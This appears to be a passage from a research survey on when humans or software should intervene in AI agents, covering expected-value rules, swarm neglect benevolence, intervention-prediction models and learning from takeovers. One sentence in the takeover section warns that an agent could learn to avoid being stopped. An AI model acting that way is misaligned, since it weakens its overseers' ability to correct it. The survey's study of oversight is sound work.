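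Some later experiments fit the idea, though software intervened rather than people. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a program could override an agent's choice of action. When it overrode the agent at 93% of opportunities, the agent's score fell by 0.07 compared with no intervention. When a rule limited it to 23%, the score rose by 0.03. Across nine decision rules, those that intervened more often tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.77). The rules also differed in other ways, so frequency may not be the only cause.

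*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025), by contrast, found that constant help did slightly better than help at a few well-chosen moments. Agents in the study could get help from a more powerful model or a search procedure. The extra interventions were mostly unnecessary but did little harm.

Similar increases in how often an agent steps in can have opposite effects on how acceptable people find its choices. *HALO* (2026) asked people to judge when AI agents should have offered help and when they should have stayed silent. Qwen3.8-27B stepped in 27 percentage points more often than Qwen3.5-9B, and people found its choices acceptable 14 points more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro stepped in 29 points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but people found its choices acceptable 15 points less often, mainly because it spoke up when they thought it should have stayed silent.

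These results make sense if the best number of interventions depends on how often an intervention improves on what the agent would have done. A helper that is nearly always better than the agent loses only time by stepping in constantly, while one that is often wrong should be more selective.

People may be closer to the second case than they think. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people corrected simulated robots over about 2,000 runs. All eight knew how to control robots remotely. The researchers estimated how well each correction would turn out compared with what the robot was about to do. By this estimate, the human action was better in only 52% to 70% of corrections. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that letting a physical robot explore was often more effective than frequent guidance when the right action was unclear. Those robots were still in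 training and could learn from their mistakes, which a booking agent may not be able to do during a task.

None of these experiments tested the 2020 hypothesis directly by assigning people to intervene at different rates. Records of ordinary use can't replace such an experiment, because people step in more when things are already going badly. Among Anthropic's staff, for example, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while success on the hardest tasks doubled, but the staff may have intervened less because the agent had improved.

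For the flight booking, how often the user intervenes probably matters less than what they know. A user who corrects the departure city is almost certainly right. If the same user keeps changing the order in which the agent checks airlines, their order may be no better than the agent's, and each change interrupts its work.

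## Can the best moment to intervene be calculated or learned?

People often miss an agent's mistakes or step in unnecessarily, so researchers have tried to use software to work out the right moment. Some calculate it by weighing the benefits of stepping in against the drawbacks. Others train models on records of when people stepped in.

### Weighing the cost against the benefit

LookOut, the scheduling assistant from 1999, used each email its user opened to estimate how likely they were to want the calendar. Opening the calendar when the user didn't want it would distract them, and failing to open it when they did would leave them to do the work by hand.

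Horvitz compares the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing. The two are equal at a certain probability, and the software should act only above it:

*threshold = cost of needless help / (cost of needless help + benefit of wanted help)*

If needless help loses 1 point and wanted help gains 4, helping is worthwhile when the probability that the user wants help is above 1/5, or 20%. This threshold is higher when the user is concentrating on something else, because a needless interruption then does more harm, and lower when the user is in a hurry, because help is worth more.

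The same reasoning applies to a user deciding whether to stop an agent, but the benefit then depends on how much of the damage a correction can still prevent. The user should step in when:

*p × r × L > c*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent has made an error, and *L* is the loss if nobody corrects it. The recoverable share, *r*, is the fraction of *L* that a correction can still prevent, and *c* is the loss caused by interrupting.

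Suppose there is a 10% chance that the booking agent has misunderstood the trip. Sorting out a wrong booking would take the user 60 minutes, and checking now would take 5 minutes, including the time to get back to their email. If correcting a misunderstanding now would save 90% of those 60 minutes, checking would save 0.1 × 0.9 × 60 − 5 = 0.4 minutes on average.

The user could also let the agent take one more step, but a correction would then save only 80% of the 60 minutes. If the user learned nothing from that step, checking after it would lose 0.2 minutes on average. But suppose the step produces a warning sign, such as strange fares, in 90% of cases with an error and 10% of cases without one. A user who checks only after seeing the sign will catch an error 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.9) and check needlessly another 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). This saves an average of 0.09 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.3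 minutes and takes 0.18 × 5 = 0.9 minutes of checking, for a net saving of 3.4 minutes, far more than checking now would save.

If the next step is to buy a non-refundable ticket, a correction afterwards recovers nothing. Waiting therefore has no value, and the user should check now, even though the expected gain is only 0.4 minutes. With these figures, waiting is better if a correction after the next step would save at least about a quarter of the loss.

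The value of waiting also depends on how well the warning sign distinguishes bad cases from good ones. If the sign appeared in 60% of bad cases and 50% of good ones, waiting for it would be worth only 0.3 minutes, slightly less than checking now. Li and colleagues found that the signs they could get from a model halfway through a run were about this weak.

The example assumes that a correction always works. If the agent followed it only half the time, checking now would save 2.7 minutes but take 5. Users also can't know most of these numbers, and experiments on interrupted agents have given different results for how fast the recoverable share falls.

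The rule is most useful when one of the numbers is extreme. A question disrupts the user very little while they are still giving instructions, or at a breakpoint in their other work. If answering takes half a minute, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an error is above about 1%, so a rough estimate of that chance is good enough.

### Asking the user first

LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted help. Asking wastes a little time when the user wants help, but it does less harm than opening the calendar when they don't. Horvitz therefore adds asking as a third option and calculates its expected value in the same way.

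The table gives invented values for each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the software does | User wants the calendar | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Asks | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Opens the calendar | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With these values, the software should do nothing if the chance that the user wants the calendar is below 29%, ask if it is between 29% and 78%, and open the calendar if it is above 78%. Users of LookOut could set the two thresholds themselves.

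Horvitz also studied when to make the offer. LookOut recorded how long people read a message before they opened the calendar themselves. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers to match. It could also learn an individual user's habits this way. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited a while, then apologised and disappeared.

Horvitz describes how the system worked but doesn't report an experiment on whether it saved people time. The timing data come from moments when users opened the calendar unprompted, which may not be the best moments to interrupt them.

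### Robots that need time to settle

So far, the only reason to wait has been to learn more, but with some systems it is better to wait even when the operator already knows exactly what to change. Researchers who study robot swarms call this neglect benevolence, because the swarm benefits from being left alone for a while. Neglect tolerance, the more familiar idea in robotics, is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance suffers.

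A robot swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots across a field to find hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together.

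When the operator sent a new direction, each robot interpreted it with a random error. The robots then repeatedly averaged their headings with their neighbours' until the headings matched. Another command added new errors and could break up the swarm if it came too soon.

Each person did the task under three conditions. In one, commands and images arrived immediately. In another, each took ten seconds to arrive, so people waited 20 seconds to see the effect of a command. The third had the same delay but added a display that predicted where the robots would be.

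| Condition | Average number of commands | Connectedness of the swarm | Targets found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The delay led people to send fewer commands, and the swarm held together better, which Walker and colleagues take as evidence of neglect benevolence. However, people found fewer targets with the delay, probably because they were steering with outdated information. With the prediction, they did about as well as with no delay. The experiment therefore shows that leaving a swarm alone for longer helps it stay together, but not that it helps people find targets.

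Operators could also tell the robots to keep a certain distance from each other. Some operators did this often, which kept the swarm together but left it further off course. Others did it less often and let the robots agree on a direction more often. Both groups found about the same number of targets, so no single timing was best.

The case for waiting is clearer in theory. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that neglect benevolence exists in a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for the best time to send a command. An invented example with one robot shows how waiting can help. The robot moves along a line towards a mark 10 metres away, and its speed in metres per second always equals its remaining distance in metres. The operator then decides it should stop at 9 metres. If they send the new command at once,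 the robot slows down as it approaches the new mark and takes 4.5 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of it. If they let it continue towards the old mark, it reaches 9 metres after 2.3 seconds, and they can stop it there.

In one example from *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016), an immediate command splits the swarm and only four robots reach the new goal, while a delayed command brings them all there. In another, the best time to send the command is after 20.6 seconds, and 10 seconds is too early. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that people can learn to come close to the best time, especially with a display that shows how much the robots agree.

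These calculations need equations that predict how the system will move, and nobody has such equations for an agent built on a language model. The theory also doesn't fit the wrong departure city well, since further searches from Philadelphia don't bring the agent any closer to Phoenix. It better fits a user who sends a second correction while the agent is still dealing with the first. If the agent has changed only one of two travel dates in the search form, it may be better to let it finish.

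### What if the user doesn't answer?

An agent that asks a question may not get an answer in time. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) argue in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that this makes it risky for the agent to make a single, final choice between asking the user and acting alone. Waiting for an answer can hold up everyone who depends on the decision, but the agent may make a bad decision if it acts alone to avoid the delay.

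They ran into this problem with Electric Elves, a system that gave members of a research group their own software assistants, called Friday. An assistant could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation. If the user seemed likely to be late for a meeting, the assistant had to decide whether to postpone it. The user knew best but might not reply, and their colleagues would be left waiting. An early version that made a single fixed choice between asking and acting "failed dramatically".

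Their solution is a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps for making a decision. In the sequence they call ADAH, the agent first tries to decide alone (A). If it can't decide in time, it changes the team's arrangements (D), for example by telling the others that the meeting will start 15 minutes late. It then tries again (A) and finally hands the decision to the user (H). The delay inconveniences the others but allows more time for a better decision.

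The agent chooses a sequence of actions with a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for planning several steps ahead when outcomes are uncertain. Planning ahead matters because one long postponement may annoy people less than several short ones.

As Scerri and colleagues expected, agents made more decisions alone when handing over control carried a larger penalty. Less obviously, they also acted alone more often when the penalty for changing the arrangements was very small or very large than when it was in between. When the penalty is very large, the agent probably can't wait for an answer. When it is very small, the agent can perhaps keep postponing the decision until it is able to make it alone.

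The research group used the system for over six months, during which the assistants made thousands of these choices. Scerri and colleagues report that the choices were consistently sensible, though they were judging their own system. Users sometimes wanted to make certain decisions themselves regardless of the calculation, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions.

When booking a flight, the agent could place a free hold on a fare, if the airline offers one, while it waits for the user to confirm the city. This would keep the recoverable share high, so the exact timing of the question would matter much less. Placing a hold is also much easier than accurately estimating when the user will reply.

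### Software that watches a whole team

In a team, a mistake may be visible only to someone who knows what each member is trying to do. *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning* (Seo, Han and Unhelkar, 2023) presents TIC, a method that tries to infer these intentions from people's actions. In one test scenario, a police officer and a firefighter have to rescue people from several places during a flood, but they can see each other only when they are close together or at certain landmarks. To reach four people stranded in a mall, they have to repair one of two bridges together, and they lose time if they go to different bridges.

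The method has three stages:

1. **Learning.** The software studies records of past attempts, some of them labelled with what each member was trying to do. From these it learns how a member with a given aim tends to behave, and how members change their aims.
2. **Inference.** During a new attempt, it uses each member's movements to estimate where they are now heading.
3. **Intervention.** It predicts how well the team will do with its current aims and with the best combination of aims. If the difference, minus the cost of interrupting, exceeds a set threshold, it recommends the better combination.

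Suppose the software predicts that the team will rescue three people if its members continue to different bridges, and six if they go to the same one. The gain from intervening is three rescues. If the designers deduct one rescue for the interruption, the net benefit is two, and the software intervenes if that exceeds the threshold. One version of the method also requires a high estimated probability for where the members are heading, to avoid interrupting a team that is already coordinated.

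The software identified the members' aims correctly over 80% of the time in two scenarios and about 60% in the other two. It still improved the teams' scores in all four with relatively few interventions, provided the researchers chose a suitable threshold. Telling the team what to do at every step produced even better scores, but carried a much larger penalty when the researchers counted each interruption. No version of the method was best in every case, and Seo and colleagues recommend simulating the team first to choose one.

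All the team members were computer programs that followed every recommendation, but a real firefighter may ignore the advice. A firefighter may also lose time reading it, and the two rescue scenarios didn't count this. The researchers set the penalty for an interruption to zero in both because they saw no good way to compare it with the number of people rescued.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, then built a coaching system on TIC and tested it with people working in pairs. When the partners' plans seem to conflict, the system prompts them to pause and suggests an improvement. In a randomised trial, which is much better evidence than the simulations, the system significantly improved pairs' performance with few interventions, and participants found it helpful and trustworthy.

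The timing may not have been responsible for the result. The suggestions contained useful information, and the pause itself may have helped, as it did for Okhuysen and Eisenhardt's groups even when the instruction that made them pause was trivial. Researchers could isolate the effect of timing by giving some pairs the same kinds of suggestion at random moments.

The system also had advantages that an ordinary assistant lacks. It could see the whole playing area, and the tasks had clear scores and a short list of possible aims. Software watching someone book a flight would have no such list of what the traveller might want.

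### Learning from people's own interventions

A developer can train a model on examples instead of estimating the drawbacks of each choice. ReHAC, from 2024, was an early system of this kind for language-model agents. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to decide at each step whether the agent or a person should act. The reward rose when the team did the task well and fell each time the person acted, so ReHAC learned from results, broadly in line with the expected-value rule.

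Guo and colleagues learned from people's behaviour instead. Their dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 records of web tasks, 20 from each of 20 people. Each person did 10 tasks that were the same for everyone and 10 that they chose themselves. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, highlighted each action before taking it, and people could pause it or take over at any time.

The size of the dataset is somewhat uncertain. Guo and colleagues report a total of 1,476 human actions, but their averages of 1.6 per standard task and 0.9 per free-choice task give about 500. The larger figure may include actions such as pausing the agent.

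They sorted the 20 people into four styles based on how often, how much and when each person stepped in, and whether they gave control back.

| Style | How often people stepped in | When | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | Left the agent to finish |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Consistently gave control back |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Took turns with the agent |
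| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Usually kept control |

They used *k*-means clustering, which always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, and they asked for four. With 20 people, that is an average of five per group. The differences between people may be real, but a larger study could easily find three styles or six.

### How well could the models predict an intervention?

Guo and colleagues then trained two open-weight models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, to predict at each step whether the user would step in. They left out the hands-off users, who had no interventions to predict. Users had stepped in at 37 of the 251 steps in the test.

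The table compares Gemma with some untrained models and two simple rules. The counts of correct predictions and false alarms come from the paper's published rates.

| Model or rule | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms | Steps judged correctly | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict one | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0.000 |
| Always predict one | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 74.1% | 0.147 |
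| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 68.1% | 0.262 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.293 |
| Gemma, untrained | 34 | 188 | 23.9% | 0.187 |
| Gemma, trained | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.303 |

The trained Gemma judged 85.3% of steps correctly, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention. It correctly predicted 8 of the 37 interventions, but its 8 false alarms offset that gain.

Guo and colleagues' main result is that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. The lower figure is Gemma's rise from 23.9% to 85.3%. Untrained Gemma did so badly because it predicted an intervention at nearly every step. Replacing it with a rule that never predicts an intervention would have produced the same improvement.

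Training made Gemma much more selective. Half of its predictions were correct, compared with 18% of Claude's, so an agent using it would rarely interrupt the user unnecessarily. But it would also miss most of the interventions, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed intervention does compared with a false alarm. The expected-value rule implies that an agent about to make a serious mistake should accept more false alarms.

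The untrained models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The ranking of the models tested also depends on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and time to reason, predicted 21 of the 37 interventions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of interventions it predicted with the share of its predictions that were correct, was 0.318, slightly above trained Gemma's 0.302.

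### The timing score

Accuracy alone can't distinguish a prediction that is one step early from one that is ten steps early. Guo and colleagues therefore devised a "Perfect Timing Score", calculated for each intervention:

*score = σ(C − 0.2 × Σd²) / σ(1)*

*C* is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise. For each false alarm before that step, *d* is how many steps early it came. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and dividing by σ(1) gives a perfect prediction a score of 1. A model that predicts the right step but raises a false alarm two steps earlier scores 0.75.

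The formula doesn't match the published results. For a model that never predicts anything, *C* is 0 and there are no false alarms, so the score should be σ(0)/σ(1) = 0.5/0.73, or 0.68, but the published score is 0. The formula also gives 0.62 to a prediction that came one step early and missed the exact moment, so never predicting would score higher.

The researchers probably used an extra, sensible rule that gives a score of zero when the model has predicted nothing by the time the user steps in. The other results seem to fit this. Trained Gemma missed 29 of the 37 interventions and raised few false alarms, so the printed formula would probably have given it a score far above 0.303. But the paper doesn't state such a rule, and anyone who applied the formula as printed would get a different ranking.

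The scores of trained Gemma (0.303) and Claude (0.293) are also too close to mean much, because the test had so few interventions that one well-timed prediction could account for the difference. When Claude reasoned before answering, it predicted 10 interventions instead of 12 and raised slightly fewer false alarms, yet its score fell to 0.164. Guo and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models hesitate, but a score this sensitive to a few predictions is weak evidence for that.

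They also trained separate versions of LLaVA for the hands-on, collaborative and takeover styles. Each version generally did best on the users it was trained for, but the hands-on version did better on the takeover group, whose data included only 11 interventions. A developer with little data about a user may therefore be better off starting with a model trained on people who step in often.

### Did users benefit?

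Guo and colleagues' web agent, PlowPilot, uses the trained models to decide when to ask for help, while their earlier agent, CowPilot, checked with users at every step. Users rated PlowPilot 36.8% higher on average across six questions, including how much control they felt and whether the agent saved them time. The average rating for saving time rose from 4.05 to 5.25 out of 7.

These are opinions, and the study doesn't show that people completed more tasks or finished them faster. Even the comparison of opinions has weaknesses. Only four of the original 20 participants came back to try PlowPilot, and they may have been the ones who liked CowPilot most. The other 12 raters had never used CowPilot, so the researchers were mostly comparing ratings from different people.

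Guo and colleagues report no significant difference between the new and returning participants. But for two of the six questions they say only that the *p*-value was above 0.01, which suggests it was below the usual cutoff of 0.05. One group also had only four people, so the test would miss most real differences.

Even if PlowPilot is better, the timing of its questions may not be the reason. Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement solely to predicting interventions, because the underlying agent stayed the same. But PlowPilot also asked less often, and people may have preferred fewer interruptions. The researchers could test this by comparing PlowPilot with an agent that asks equally often at random moments.

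### What the records leave out

A record of when people stepped in doesn't show when they should have. If a user doesn't notice that the agent is mistakenly searching from Philadelphia, the record marks that step as one where no help was needed. A model trained on many such records will learn to give no warning about the mistakes people usually miss, where a warning would be most useful. It may also learn to prompt people for corrections that they make out of habit and that don't improve the result.

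The record may also lack the reason for an intervention. Some of Guo and colleagues' participants discovered what they wanted only when they saw the agent choose something else, such as the wrong brand of toothpaste, so nothing on the page before then would have revealed the preference. A model could more easily learn that people step in when the agent meets a captcha or repeats a failed action.

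Developers could improve the training data by recording how each task ended and, where possible, rerunning it from the same point without the intervention. This would show whether stepping in had helped, which is the information required to apply the expected-value rule. Reruns are feasible on copies of websites, but not on live sites when an action can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

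Until such data exist, a booking agent could use learned predictions for questions where a mistake is easy to fix, such as seat preferences. It should still stop before payment, even if the model predicts that this user won't step in.

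## How does an agent adapt to a partner without being interrupted?

People who work alongside an agent reveal a lot about their plans through what they pick up, which pages they open and where they go next. An adaptive agent uses these actions to adjust its behavior as they work, so nobody has to stop and explain. The main methods differ in what the agent observes and how quickly it can adapt.

| Method | What the agent observes | What changes | How fast | What it assumes about the person |
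|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | The person's actions | The probability of each possible goal | A little after every action | They have one of a known set of goals and act sensibly |
| Training with many partners | A great many practice games | The agent's general habits | Slowly, before it meets the person | They resemble some practice partner |
| Ad hoc teamwork | A stranger's first moves or messages | The agent's estimate of what kind of partner this is | Within one task | They fit a familiar type, or can agree on terms |
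| Learning from takeovers | When people take control, and what they do | The agent's future actions | Usually over many attempts | They step in for a good reason |
| Language-model notes | Actions and words | A written summary of the partner's aims | At the next step | Their words and actions mean what they usually mean |

### Inferring a goal from actions

Suppose a person and a robot are making soup, and the person is about to fetch either onions or plates. The robot should fetch the other. It starts by giving each goal a probability of 0.5. People don't always walk in a straight line, so a step towards the onions has a probability of 0.8 if the person is after onions and 0.3 if they are after plates. After each such step, the robot applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives:

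*new P(onions) = 0.8 × P(onions) / (0.8 × P(onions) + 0.3 × P(plates))*

The first step raises the probability of onions to 0.73, the second to 0.88 and the third to 0.95. By then the robot can reasonably go for the plates.

If the person now decides to get the plates instead, each step away from the onions has a probability of 0.2 under the old goal and 0.7 under the new one. The robot's estimate of the probability that the person wants onions falls to 0.84, then 0.61, then 0.31. Until the third step, the robot still treats onions as the more likely goal and heads for the same plates as the person, a conflict the person could have prevented by telling it about the change in one sentence.

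The central trade-off between adaptation and intervention is between sparing the person's attention and correcting the agent quickly. Adaptation requires nothing extra from the person, but the agent may do the wrong thing while it gathers evidence. An intervention takes the person's attention but works immediately if the agent acts on it properly.

The delay also grows with the robot's confidence. After ten steps towards the onions, the robot would need to see eight contrary steps to reverse its estimate. One remedy is for the robot to assume a 10% chance before each step that the person has switched goals. Two contrary steps are then enough, however long the person has been walking towards the onions. The drawback is that the robot can never be more than about 94% sure of a goal, even if the person never switches.

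Real tasks have many goals and many ways to reach each one. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built a robot that cooks with a partner who has one of 30 recipes in mind. The robot has a set of plausible ways to make each recipe and averages over them to estimate how likely an action is for that recipe. It assumes that the partner's recipe is on its list and that the partner won't switch to another.

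Many recipes start with the same steps, so the robot is slow to work out which one a person is making. If people making oatmeal and people making a parfait are equally likely to fetch a spoon, seeing someone fetch one doesn't help the robot tell which of the two they are making. Ghose and colleagues have the robot do these shared steps itself, which leaves the person with the steps that distinguish the recipes. In simulations where a recipe took 18.7 steps on average, the team needed 0.7 extra steps with this approach, compared with 11 extra with a method that updated its estimate but didn't try to prompt revealing actions.

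Even so, the robot usually made its last wrong guess about halfway through the recipe. The simulated partners also followed their recipes faithfully, and in the two trials with a physical robot, the partner was one of the researchers.

People can help an agent infer their goal sooner by deliberately choosing actions that reveal it. Suppose a soup and a salad both need a knife and a bowl, fetched in either order. A robot that expects only efficient behaviour learns nothing from the order. But if the person fetches the bowl first to hint that they want salad, and the robot reads it as a hint, one action is enough. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that in a certain class of tasks this kind of reasoning identifies the goal in a single step, while standard inference can improve only up to a limit. They tested this on a simple block-building example,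 but someone absorbed in cooking probably won't think about how the robot will interpret each action.

*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that adapts when its partner switches recipes partway through. The robot keeps several selections of the person's past actions, each fitting some recipe. When a new action fits none of them, it infers a switch and looks for earlier actions that could still be useful, starting with those common to many recipes. In one trial, a researcher began a berry smoothie and then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot soon identified the new goal as a parfait. A Bayesian method that allowed for switching, but relied on a short history of actions, didn't identify it until the final step.

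The new method also did better in simulations of 870 pairs of recipes, including simulations in which the person made a mistake at one step in ten. But each simulated person switched recipes only once, and no action could be repeated. A real cook may fetch a second bowl because the first was dirty, and the robot would have to distinguish this from a change of plan.

### Practising with many kinds of partner

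An agent can also prepare for unfamiliar partners before meeting them. Much of this research uses Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and serve soup in a cramped kitchen. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll and colleagues trained agents by having them play with copies of themselves. The agents did very well together but much worse with people. Agents trained this way can come to depend on habits that a person doesn't share, such as always circling the kitchen clockwise. Agents that practised with a model of human players, built from recorded games, worked better with people.

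In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues trained an agent to work with people without using recordings of people. They first trained a set of partner agents separately, so that each developed its own habits, and saved copies from different stages of training so that the partners varied in skill. The new agent then practised with all of them. When paired with people, it scored higher than agents trained with copies of themselves or with a model of human players.

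This kind of training happens before the agent plays with the person. During a game, the agent can adjust only in ways it has already learned, for example by waiting longer if its partner has been slow. It may still adapt poorly to a partner unlike any in its training.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many to list, so the assistant estimates what type of block belongs at each of 1,100 positions and revises these estimates as the player works. An assistant trained with a standard form of reinforcement learning learned to build almost nothing, because it lost points for wrong blocks and couldn't tell which blocks were right.

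Training the assistant required a simulated player. The table compares four of the candidates with real people. A lower prediction error means the simulated player better predicted what people did when they built alone.

| Simulated player | Prediction error | House finished after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to score well (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Trained only to score well (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
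| Trained to imitate people | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation plus planning | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The players trained only to score well built about three times as much as people in the first three minutes, so an assistant that practised with them would be preparing for an unrealistically fast partner. The imitators made human-like choices but fell behind real people, probably because small errors accumulated. Adding planning brought them close to human speed.

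The assistant trained with this last partner built about 26% of the house and reduced the simulated player's actions from 245 to 179. Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

The recordings used for the simulated player came from only five people, in 18 sessions. The plan for each house was also fixed from the start, so the training would not have prepared the assistant for someone who changes the plan while building.

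### Joining a team of strangers

In ad hoc teamwork, a problem Stone and colleagues set out in 2010, an agent has to work with partners it has never trained with and without any plan agreed in advance. A common approach gives the agent a library of partner types and uses Bayes' rule to infer which type its partner is, much as the soup robot infers goals. One type of cook might stick to a single job, while another does whatever is nearest. If a person who has been chopping onions picks up a plate because it is within reach, the second type becomes more likely, and the robot should stop relying on that person to supply the onions.

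Language models can also talk to a stranger, which ought to make adapting easier. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move. The researchers gave them no rules for communicating.

Nearly all the models did worse working with a copy of themselves than alone, even though the lone model had to combine the same two incomplete maps. In one failed attempt, an agent gave positions as row then column, and its partner read them as column then row. Neither noticed the mismatch at first because the start, (1,1), and the finish, (5,5), are the same in either order.

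Opening messages seem to matter a lot. A stronger model, o3, began by defining its coordinates, stating where it was, and asking for the missing squares. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained its symbols but not its coordinates. When a strong model wrote the first few messages and a weaker one took over, the pair did much better than two weak models.

Newer models may do better, and none of the partners were human. Still, the coordinate example shows why even an agent that adapts well may need some explicit coordination at the start. An agent that takes "cheap" to mean the lowest fare can watch its user for a long time without learning that they meant the lowest price including a suitcase.

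### Learning from takeovers

When a person takes control of an agent, the system can record what the agent was doing and what the person did instead. Developers use these records to train the agent, so that people need to take over less often. Most of this research concerns robots and simulated cars.

The simplest method trains the agent to copy the person in the situations where they took over. But a careful driver takes over before the car is in danger, so the records contain few examples of how to get out of danger. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, extend each correction to the steps that would have followed. Suppose a car is heading for a barrier and the person steers left. The system predicts where the car would have gone if it had continued straight on, and trains the agent to prefer steering left at those positions too. In its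 simplest form, the training tries to increase this share:

*P(left) / (P(left) + P(straight))*

If the agent currently steers left with probability 0.2 and goes straight with probability 0.6, the share is 25%. The designers have to choose how many future positions to include, because training on too few misses the most dangerous ones, while training on too many favors steering left in places where the person would have braked.

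*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes another way to get such comparisons. While the person is in control, the robot's software keeps predicting what the robot would have done. Training then treats the person's actions as better than these predictions, except for any prediction the person accepts when they hand back control.

People's corrections can be poor, as the eight participants in *Q-OIL* showed. That method therefore combines copying with a bonus for the actions people took during a takeover. The bonus encourages the robot to try similar actions, and it has less influence as takeovers become rarer.

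A bonus of this kind can also reward the robot for the mistakes that made the person take over, because reinforcement learning normally passes credit back from each step to the steps that led to it. *Q-OIL* avoids this by keeping two estimates of how well things are going, one with the bonus and one without, and passing back only the second. The opposite danger is that an agent learns to avoid being stopped, which is a reason not to judge training only by how rarely people take over.

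### What the timing of a takeover reveals

The timing of an intervention is also evidence about what the agent did beforehand. *MILE* (2025), by Korkmaz and Bıyık, assumes that people take over when their own action would be better than the one they expect from the robot, by enough to justify the effort. People have to predict the robot's next move because they decide before seeing it. They are also less likely to step in when the robot is carrying a plastic jar than a glass one, because less is at stake.

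If this is right, a takeover doesn't prove that the robot's last action was bad. In the pilot study for *Q-OIL*, the researchers estimated that the robot's actions were about as good at the moment of a takeover as at other times. People tended to step in when the robot had recently stopped getting closer to success or had started to slip back. Training that penalizes only the last action would therefore miss most of the problem.

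*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections of a robot arm to test two accounts of how a person judges the robot's behaviour before taking over. In the first, the behaviour seems steadily worse to the person until they step in. In the second, it seems to improve before it gets worse. Software trained on the first account predicted the time of the takeover with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 for the second.

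The software also did better when it compared each moment only with the next one than when it assumed every earlier moment was better than every later one. A takeover therefore seems to be better evidence of a recent decline than of how good each part of the run was. However, Wang and Fitzgerald gave the software the person's true goal for these predictions and used only runs in which the person stepped in. An agent in actual use would have to estimate both the goal and whether the person would take over at all.

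The corrections came from an experiment in which 120 people supervised a robot arm as it put blocks into holes. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) reports 3,585 corrections in total. The other analysis used only the 876 from the first 90% of the arm's planned movement, so about three-quarters seem to have come in the last tenth, when the robot had little left to learn from their timing.

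Wang and colleagues also used timing to infer where the person wanted the block. For each possible location, their software estimates how likely a correction would have been at that moment, then applies Bayes' rule. If the arm is moving smoothly towards the red hole, an early correction makes red less likely. The estimate improved when the software combined timing with where the person first grabbed the arm and which way they pushed it, as long as the analysis left out the latest corrections. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, because the arm's final position already showed where the block should go.

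A person who doesn't step in is harder to interpret, since they may approve of what the agent is doing, expect it to recover, or be looking at something else. When people step in also depends on what they think of the agent. In earlier work by the same group, people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent.

Most of these methods change the agent over many attempts, so the person who takes over may see little benefit during the current task. The Minecraft assistant could respond faster. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others. It didn't need retraining, because the broken block changed its estimate of the plan. A single correction can therefore make many others unnecessary if the agent treats it as evidence about the goal and not just about one block.

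### Language models that keep notes on their partner

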